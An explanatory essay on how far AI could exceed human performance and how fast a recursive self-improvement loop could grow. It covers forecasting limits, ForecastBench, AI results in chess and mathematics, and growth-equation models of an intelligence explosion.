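Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides $e_0$ by 1,000, which adds $2 \log_2 1000$, or about 20 days, however precise the original measurement was.

| Improvement in precision | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| 1 million times | 39.9 |
| 1 billion times | 59.8 |

Extending the forecast by a full year would take measurements about $10^{55}$ times as precise. The two-day doubling time is an example, and real systems differ, but a different value would only scale the figures in the right-hand column up or down. A more intelligent forecaster could use better equations or choose better places to put the instruments, but thinking harder would not recover information that the instruments never recorded.

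Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* quotes the conclusion of Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered the "butterfly effect" in weather forecasting, that precise forecasts of the very distant future seem impossible. The article also argues that the future is not determined, so the same present could lead to several futures. The argument from chaos holds without this more controversial claim because, as Noah Smith points out on Noahpinion, small errors would grow the same way in a fully deterministic universe.

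Chaos still leaves room for superhuman performance. It rules out forecasting the temperature at noon on a particular day next July, but not estimating the month's average well. It also matters less to someone who can intervene. Nobody can predict where an upright broom will fall a minute from now, but a person can balance it on one hand by making small corrections. A machine with faster reactions and better sensors could control systems that it could not predict far ahead.

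### Are people already close to the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already near the ceiling on many important tasks. In a passage Smith quotes, they write that AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from the randomness of the events themselves and no amount of skill can remove. They make the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

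In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on joint work, Narayanan distinguishes three things that can limit human performance. The limit is computation in chess, something intrinsic to the task in writing, and a lack of knowledge in medical research. A bigger computer directly removes only the first limit. He argues that most tasks are not limited by computation in the way chess is.

This is narrower than the position critics sometimes attribute to Narayanan and Kapoor. In their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and say they are not claiming that progress will stop there. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against a broader thesis, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

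The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what irreducible error means. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The expected Brier score of a forecast is the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. Lower scores are better, and skill can reduce only the second term. For an event with a true probability of 70 percent, the first term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 percent has an expected score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who would say 70 percent, can improve on that by only 0.01.

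However, the "true probability" depends on what the forecaster could have known. Suppose there are many such events, and an unnoticed clue would divide them into two equal groups, with probabilities of 95 and 45 percent. The average is still 70 percent, but the lowest possible score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, because some of the error that looked irreducible came from not knowing the clue. So evidence that people use the clues they know about as well as possible doesn't show that they are close to the limit for a machine that can find more.

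### ForecastBench

The best test so far of the prediction about geopolitics is ForecastBench, a benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

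Dominus (2026) describes the benchmark in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of its data and code. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The rest are "market" questions from four prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of real events. For market questions, forecasters see the platform's estimate or price from ten days before their forecast is due.

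The human forecasts are much older than the AI systems they are compared with. They come from one round in July 2024, answered by 39 superforecasters. By August 2026, the outcomes of 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions were known. The AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so the benchmark adjusts each score for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due.

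Cassi AI built the highest-ranked system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14 and 16 percent. None of these results is strong evidence either that the systems differ from the superforecasters in accuracy or that they match them.

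AI did better on the dataset questions, where it had matched the superforecasters in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that uses only dataset questions. The institute suggests that machines may have a natural advantage on these questions because they involve looking up a lot of data and calculating how often things happen. It considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement, since they are often about unique events. Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

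Dominus shows that this last result is weaker evidence than it seems. On the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 50, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Someone who repeated the market price given in the question would have scored about 70.9. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than that price. With so many entries, a few will look good by luck. After correcting for this, Dominus found that none had demonstrably beaten the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

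The market price also explains much of the skill of ordinary models. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always forecasting 50 percent. The leading entries have search tools that these models lack. The superforecasters also saw the price, so its use doesn't make their comparison with the leading entries unfair, but that comparison mostly measures who can add a little to what a crowd already believes.

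Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting services, raised other objections in *Not So Fast*. It says that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts in 2024 and worked largely alone, although a randomised trial had found that teams consistently beat individuals. It also says that some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, are unlike the novel geopolitical problems its clients ask about. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its point about teams matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

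Good Judgment also reports on a Financial Times test of forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 92 percent would also have been reasonable, and one decision can't show who has better judgement.

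Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, although *AI is not normal technology* argues that it is failing or soon will. We would expect AI to be on par with individual superforecasters if both had reached a ceiling, but also if AI were passing the human level on its way to something much better. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old human forecasts, but only the trend over several years can show whether AI is levelling off at the human level or passing it.

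### How much room forecasting might have

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He was responding to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of bets on American football and predictions of box office takings. The study found that prediction markets had only 3 to 6 percent less error than simple statistical models, which suggested to Reeves that little predictable information was left.

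Alexander answers that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep their games uncertain, and nobody does this for wars or elections. The sports markets beat a forecast of 50 percent for everything by 0.04 Brier points. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform with mostly geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13. This shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but not how much more predictable it could become.

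To estimate the limit roughly, Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts Samotsvety, perhaps the best human team, at 40 to 50. He then supposes that the best possible AI is ahead of the best humans by the same margin as in some other comparison.

| Margin used | AI's score | Its average forecast for an event that will happen, when the market says 50% |
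|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander describes some of the numbers behind the scale as napkin maths, and the margins are analogies, not measurements of how much anyone could know about the future. The right-hand column is the most useful part. In it, even an AI as far above human forecasters as chess programs are above champions would still be quite unsure about most questions on which the market is evenly split.

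Averages also hide differences in how predictable questions are. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend very little on chance, so someone who understood AI and economics perfectly might nearly be able to work out the answer. The same level of understanding would not let anyone work out who will win a football match between equal teams.

### Chess, Go and mathematics

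Chess has no chance or hidden information, so only limits on computation keep a player from perfect play. Alexander uses handicaps to measure how far humans fall short. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, starting the machine one pawn down was enough to give humans the advantage again. Today's programs can give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, so even the best human players are at least that far from perfect. A three-pawn handicap is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

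Chess programs' lead over humans cannot grow forever. Alexander consulted Anthropic's model Fable, which estimated that perfect play would be worth a handicap of three to five pawns against grandmasters and predicted that no program could ever win after giving up its queen. Alexander could not follow its reasoning. If the estimate is right, programs have already gained about half to four-fifths of the possible advantage over grandmasters, and gaining the rest would make little practical difference to the people they beat.

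Go had a similar history, and in 2026 so did mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The company counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Complete computer-checkable proofs accompanied 42 percent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's best public service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000.

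On 20 November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that specialists in the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters had still expected a solution in 2035 just a week earlier. Alpöge wrote that he started from ideas that worked in a simpler case and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

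The results went beyond a few lucky successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. AI produced some of the solutions by itself, and people found others with a great deal of help from it.

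Most of AI's results did not come from searching for counterexamples, which is closer to brute force than to mathematical insight. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 21 percent of OpenAI's results. In djbinder's wider sample of 300 problems, counterexamples accounted for a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

These results show that human mathematicians were performing well below the limits set by logic and complexity theory. Mathematics resembles chess in that a proof requires no new measurements, involves no luck and can be checked by a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they said only that tasks like chess are relatively few. But their distinction did little to help predict how far AI could go in mathematics.

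The success rate does not show how much further performance can rise. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved about 9 percent of the problems it received, and the company did not publish a list of the model's failures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Some of the unsolved problems may be impossible to settle, and the next model may solve others.

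Mathematics also involves more than solving problems. After an earlier OpenAI result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. There is no agreed way to score how good a question is or how fruitful a theory is, so it is much harder to say how far AI could surpass people at producing them.

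The amount of headroom in a subject also does not measure how useful it would be to fill it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He thought critics who dwelt on this misunderstood mathematics, which eventually leads to advances in the rest of science and technology. That is a reasonable reading of history, but those advances can take a long time, and most other sciences require experiments. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes this point about physics, where several theories may be equally consistent and only an experiment can decide between them. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, without obtaining a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

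### More data or better reasoning

Smith offers a different reason to expect superhuman performance, one that holds even if people already reason about as well as anyone can. He suspects that humans may be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into judgement. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like any other fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith doubts that AI will ever be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant.

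He argues that AI can combine human-style intelligence with a computer's capacity for data. Refining rare earths, a group of metals that are difficult to separate, depends on many small tricks, as glassmaking at Zeiss does. Chinese companies have accumulated their refining tricks over four decades. An AI system with recordings from a whole American refinery could suggest a small change, see whether it helped and try another. Many changes would fail, but the refinery could keep the ones that worked.

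More data lowers the error that even a perfect reasoner would make, as noticing the missed clue does in the Brier example, so performance can improve without better reasoning. The argument is weaker where the data do not exist. A refinery can run thousands of small trials, but the world has had few presidential elections and fewer nuclear crises, and adding sensors would not produce more of them. Even in a refinery, progress depends on how fast each trial runs.

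Forecasters therefore have to estimate how far performance can rise above the human level separately for each domain, and sometimes for each step within one. In drug development, for instance, an AI system might be vastly better than people at choosing a molecule to test but no faster at finding out whether patients are still healthy five years later. Choosing better molecules would still help because fewer trials would fail, but it could not shorten the wait for each patient's result.

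If some important tasks leave little room to improve on human performance, no machine could far exceed people at every important task. This is a smaller obstacle to superintelligence than it may appear, because a slight advantage can add up when it is used often. A gambler who wins 54 percent of even-money bets may just look lucky after ten bets, but after a thousand bets of equal size, the chance of being ahead is about 99 percent.

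## The mathematics of self-improvement

Headroom limits how far AI can rise above the human level, but a forecast of takeoff also needs an account of how quickly AI would get there. Bostrom gave one in the form of a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book, states as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

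Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do all the research, optimisation power depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once the system does its own research, optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence.

Suppose optimisation power doubles whenever intelligence does. If recalcitrance stays the same, each doubling of intelligence also doubles its growth rate, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also doubles, the two changes cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance halves, each doubling makes intelligence grow four times as fast. The ratio is compatible with all three outcomes, so it can't be used to forecast growth until someone chooses a unit of intelligence and a rule for how recalcitrance changes.

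### The growth equation

Many recent models use a simple rule:

$$\dot{A} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is the capability of AI, $\dot{A}$ is how much it increases per year, $k$ sets the overall pace, and $r$ determines how strongly past progress speeds up further progress. The three cases above correspond to $r = 1$, $r = 0$ and $r = 2$. If $A$ starts at 1, the solution is $e^{kt}$ when $r = 1$, and otherwise

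$$A(t) = \left[1 - (r-1)kt\right]^{-1/(r-1)}$$

The table shows three of these curves with $k$ at 1 per year.

| Years | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 10.6 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | infinite |

If $r$ is 0.5, AI gains more capability each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If $r$ is 1, the percentage rate is constant. If $r$ is 1.2, the percentage rate doubles every time capability rises 32-fold. The first 32-fold rise takes 2.5 years, the second 1.25 years and the third about seven and a half months. Because each rise takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them take a total of five years, so the curve reaches infinity after five years.

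Ord calls growth of this kind singular. He doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and most researchers assume that something will slow the growth first. Until then, the equation could still be a good guide over a very large range of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity, a much stricter meaning than usual.

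Takeoff can be slow even when $r$ is above 1. With $r$ at 1.01 and the same $k$, the curve takes a hundred years to reach infinity, and for the first few years it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential.

### Where r comes from

Researchers usually derive $r$ from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It belongs to semi-endogenous growth theory, in which technology comes from research but keeps growing only if the number of researchers does too. Jones's equation is

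$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where:

- $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity.
- $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.
- $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more each advance slows the growth rate of technology, unless more researchers join.

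To apply this to AI, Ord follows earlier economists in letting $A$ stand for the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the available computing power $C$ multiplied by efficiency, so $L = CA$. This product is also known as effective compute. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

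If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth is singular when $\lambda > \beta$, that is, when the extra research labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the same computers supply twice as much labour, which raises the growth rate by 52 percent. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers it by 24 percent. Together the two effects raise the growth rate by about 15 percent, and $r$ is 1.2. If $\beta$ were 0.8 instead, each doubling would lower the growth rate by 13 percent.

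Some papers use $r$ for $\lambda/\beta$. This ratio is easier to estimate because, when technology grows steadily, it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both versions of $r$ exceed 1 under the same conditions, but they otherwise differ. In the example, the ratio is 1.5, and using it in the growth equation by mistake would move the predicted infinity from five years to two.

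### What the simple model leaves out

The model describes only one loop, in which AI software improves AI software. Cunningham and colleagues show how to combine several loops. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and adding up the loops gives a total that plays the same role as $r$. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 percent, that loop adds 0.4 to the total. A shortage of computing power, data or human judgement can weaken any link, so the total may rise above 1 for a while and then fall back.

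*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger model of this kind with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research, with 5 percent automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

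Loops too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can therefore sustain one together. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proves a similar result for organisations that learn from each other. He defines a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, as the boost that a small gain gives to later research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In the simple model, it equals $\lambda$ divided by $\beta$. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories produces a gain of 0.7 in its own next round and 0.4 in the other's. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains would die away. If both make a gain of 1, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, a total of 1.1, and the gains grow.

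The simple model also measures efficiency, which is an odd choice for a theory of intelligence. Ord calls its outcome a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this approach implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces with a given amount of computing power. More efficient AI adds labour only on the tasks it can already do, so a feedback loop may also need AI to learn new ones. Ord still sees the simple model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

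The exponent $\lambda$ may not be constant either. Even with $\lambda$ at 0.6, the equation allows research to go as fast as anyone likes, provided that enough researchers work on it at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit, and the outcome depends on how fast it rises:

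- If it keeps up with the amount of research effort, the explosion happens as in the simple model.
- If it falls behind research effort but rises faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI agents can share code and experimental results without years of training, so Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine researchers could raise the limit a great deal. But a single large increase would not remove it. Researchers have hardly studied how quickly the limit might rise after that. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

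### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation $\dot{A} = kA^r$, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is only a result of raising $A$ to a power. An alternative is

$$\dot{A} = A \ln A$$

This could describe a population of AI researchers who learn from each other's work, so that each becomes slightly more productive as the population grows. If $A$ starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, about 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. The curve eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite at every date.

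To find out whether a growth equation reaches infinity, one can add up the time that each small gain takes. If capability grows at a rate $f(A)$, a gain of $dA$ takes $dA/f(A)$ years, so the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level $A_0$ is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)}\, dA$$

The integral is five years for $A^{1.2}$ starting at 1, as before, but it diverges for $A \ln A$. Only a narrow range of equations produces growth between exponential and singular. Ord says this range would be little more than an interesting footnote if improvement were continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in steps.

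### Generation time

Each step takes time, since someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one self-improvement cycle the generation time. If it is fixed, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

Continuous growth can produce enormously different results from growth in yearly steps. Suppose that $A$ starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of $A^2$ per year. It reaches infinity after one year. If $A$ instead gains $A^2$ at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity.

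For growth to be singular, the generation time has to shrink. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times of all the steps, however many there are, add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the steps add up to infinity.

Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum. Steps of 1/2 a year, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one year. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their total eventually exceeds any number of years. The total gain can grow without limit even if the gain per step doesn't increase. Adding 1 at every step is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on.

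Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme loops. In the first, each step multiplies $A$ by $2^A$, but the generation time shrinks only as $1/n$, where $n$ is the step number, so growth is not singular. In the second, each step adds only $1/n$ to $A$, but the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, and growth is singular.

These examples also show that whether a loop is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If the first step takes a year and $A$ starts at 1, the non-singular loop produces a 620-digit number in just over two years. The singular loop takes about a century to reach infinity, and after fifty years $A$ has risen by only about 69.

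### Solomonoff's example and a three-month floor

Ord's main illustration comes from Ray Solomonoff, who invented the prediction method inside AIXI. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while researchers think at human speed, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total can never exceed

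$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version, which uses the same numbers. The original, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), is more complicated. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years and that society buys artificial researchers gradually. Its equations reach infinity after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years, depending on how much society spends on these researchers. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold for the 11.1-year case.

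Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take the same time as before.

| Computing speed, compared with the start | Years needed, no floor | Years needed, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
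| 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

From 3.75 years on, speed doubles every three months, so it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. The floor keeps speed finite, but it still rises a millionfold in less than eight years.

Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. Some loops are already fast. For example, an AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. But each of these fast loops covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and its gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Designing better pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably without bringing any close to zero.

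Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth, as they did before AI could help.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time shrinks, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

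On this account, an intelligence explosion in the usual sense happens in the second phase. The third phase could change the world more because growth is fastest then, even though the growth rate has stopped rising.

Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion using a continuous equation with a delay. If his reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, a small gain can grow by at most 50 percent every six months, however much money and computing power a company adds. More resources would speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining may look ordinary at first.

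The theorem also limits what a growth chart can show. If capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth is faster than exponential. But if this pattern continued, capability would follow $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, and remain finite at every point in time. Because the conditions for singular growth concern the whole future of the loop, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule it out. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

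### Infinity on one scale and 100 percent on another

Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system does one-hour tasks and gets 90 percent of them right, so it averages 10 hours between failures. If its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month, the average reaches 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine and infinity after ten. The mean time between failures therefore reaches a singularity, although accuracy has risen in a straight line.

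Hutter found the same effect in chess. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and a program's intelligence $I$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. If the program is scored by $1/(1-I)$ instead, its score goes to infinity at the end of that year. Hutter preferred the original scale because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5.

Ord is less confident that one scale is more natural than another. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo ratings. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength in a standard model of who beats whom, so their strength in that model has grown exponentially. Taking logarithms can also turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth, as it does with $A \ln A$. It cannot remove a true infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity also grows without limit when the quantity does. The choice of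 scale therefore affects whether growth is faster than exponential more than it affects whether growth is singular.

Accuracy, unlike a logarithm, has a maximum of 100 percent. The same problem could affect a popular measure from the research organisation METR, which rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. A system that never failed at such tasks, however long, would have an infinite score. It could still lack creativity or need far more data than a person to learn something new, and another system might do harder tasks with much less computing power.

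Anyone who claims that AI is growing explosively therefore needs to specify the measure and what its highest values mean. A measure of speed or efficiency fits the theory best, because a faster system can shorten the time needed to produce the next generation. Perfect accuracy on a fixed set of tasks may not shorten that time at all.

### What a ceiling does to the curve

The growth equation has no ceiling for any value of $r$. Even when $r$ is −1, so that progress slows sharply as AI improves, capability keeps rising like the square root of time and eventually passes every finite level. The equation therefore cannot reproduce Chalmers's series in which gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent add up to about 21 percent. Anyone who thinks that intelligence has a limit has to add it as a separate term, for example

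$$\dot{A} = A^{1.2}\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the ceiling. While $A$ is far below $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and makes almost no difference. As $A$ approaches $K$, the bracket falls to zero and growth stops, so the whole curve is shaped like an S.

Let 1 be the human level. The table shows how long AI takes to reach 10 and 1,000 times that level under different ceilings.

| Ceiling | Years to 10 times the human level | Years to 1,000 times the human level |
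|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.3 | never |
| 2 | never | never |

A ceiling of a million delays the thousandfold rise by less than three hours, and even a ceiling of 2,000 delays it by about two and a half months. The mere existence of a limit is therefore a poor argument against a fast takeoff. A critic has to show that the limit is close to the human level, and its position depends on physics, data and chance in each field. The table uses an invented value of $r$, but the same reasoning applies to any curve that a distant ceiling hardly affects at first.

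In Burtsev's model, progress stops accelerating before AI reaches the limit of what its current methods allow. Research gets harder without bound as AI approaches that limit, so the reproduction number falls towards zero. With his illustrative settings, and if the boost from each gain stayed constant, the number would start at 3 and fall to 1 when AI was two-thirds of the way to the limit. Progress would be fastest at that point and then slow down. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another acceleration.

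An explosion could also stop far below the highest possible intelligence. Ord points out that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might each impose a lower ceiling, and that AI systems with different starting points might end at different levels. Forecasters who imagine an explosion ending in a perfectly rational superintelligence are therefore making an extra assumption. A ceiling may also limit one quantity but not another. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the capabilities of AI models were close to a hard limit, they could hardly improve even while algorithms became more efficient at an accelerating rate.

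### Is explosive speed explosive intelligence?

Most of these equations describe how fast or how cheaply machines can think. Hutter asked whether an explosion in speed would also be an explosion in intelligence. He imagined a society of minds in a simulated world, running on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it, after which its activity might look like random noise. Neither group sees anyone become more intelligent.

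If extra computing power is used to add more minds instead, each one remains as intelligent as before. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear sign that larger groups make better decisions. Giving each mind more time to think about what it observes should improve its decisions, although there may be a limit to how much it can learn from the same information.

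Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. No agent can score higher than AIXI on the universal intelligence score, but he thought this did not necessarily imply one. He doubted that humans are near any upper limit, but could not rule this out. He noted that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and not just because they are faster. Even a very small advantage near the top of the scale might be decisive, as a fraction of a second can be in a race.

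Hutter thought an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms. In the simple version of the later economic models, by contrast, efficiency can explode while computing power stays constant. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But companies were also adding computing power throughout those years, and researchers used it to find the better algorithms, so this record does not show what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

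The distinction between speed and intelligence matters less for takeoff than it might seem. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. But speed alone would achieve much less in research that has to wait for slow experiments.

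## How strong the self-improvement loop is in practice

The growth equations can produce explosive growth or growth that slowly fades, depending on a few numbers. The most important is the return to research, meaning how much AI improves for a given increase in research effort. The others are how much research effort grows as AI improves, and how much scarce experiments limit that effort. Until 2026, outsiders had to infer these numbers from public records.

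### Are ideas getting harder to find?

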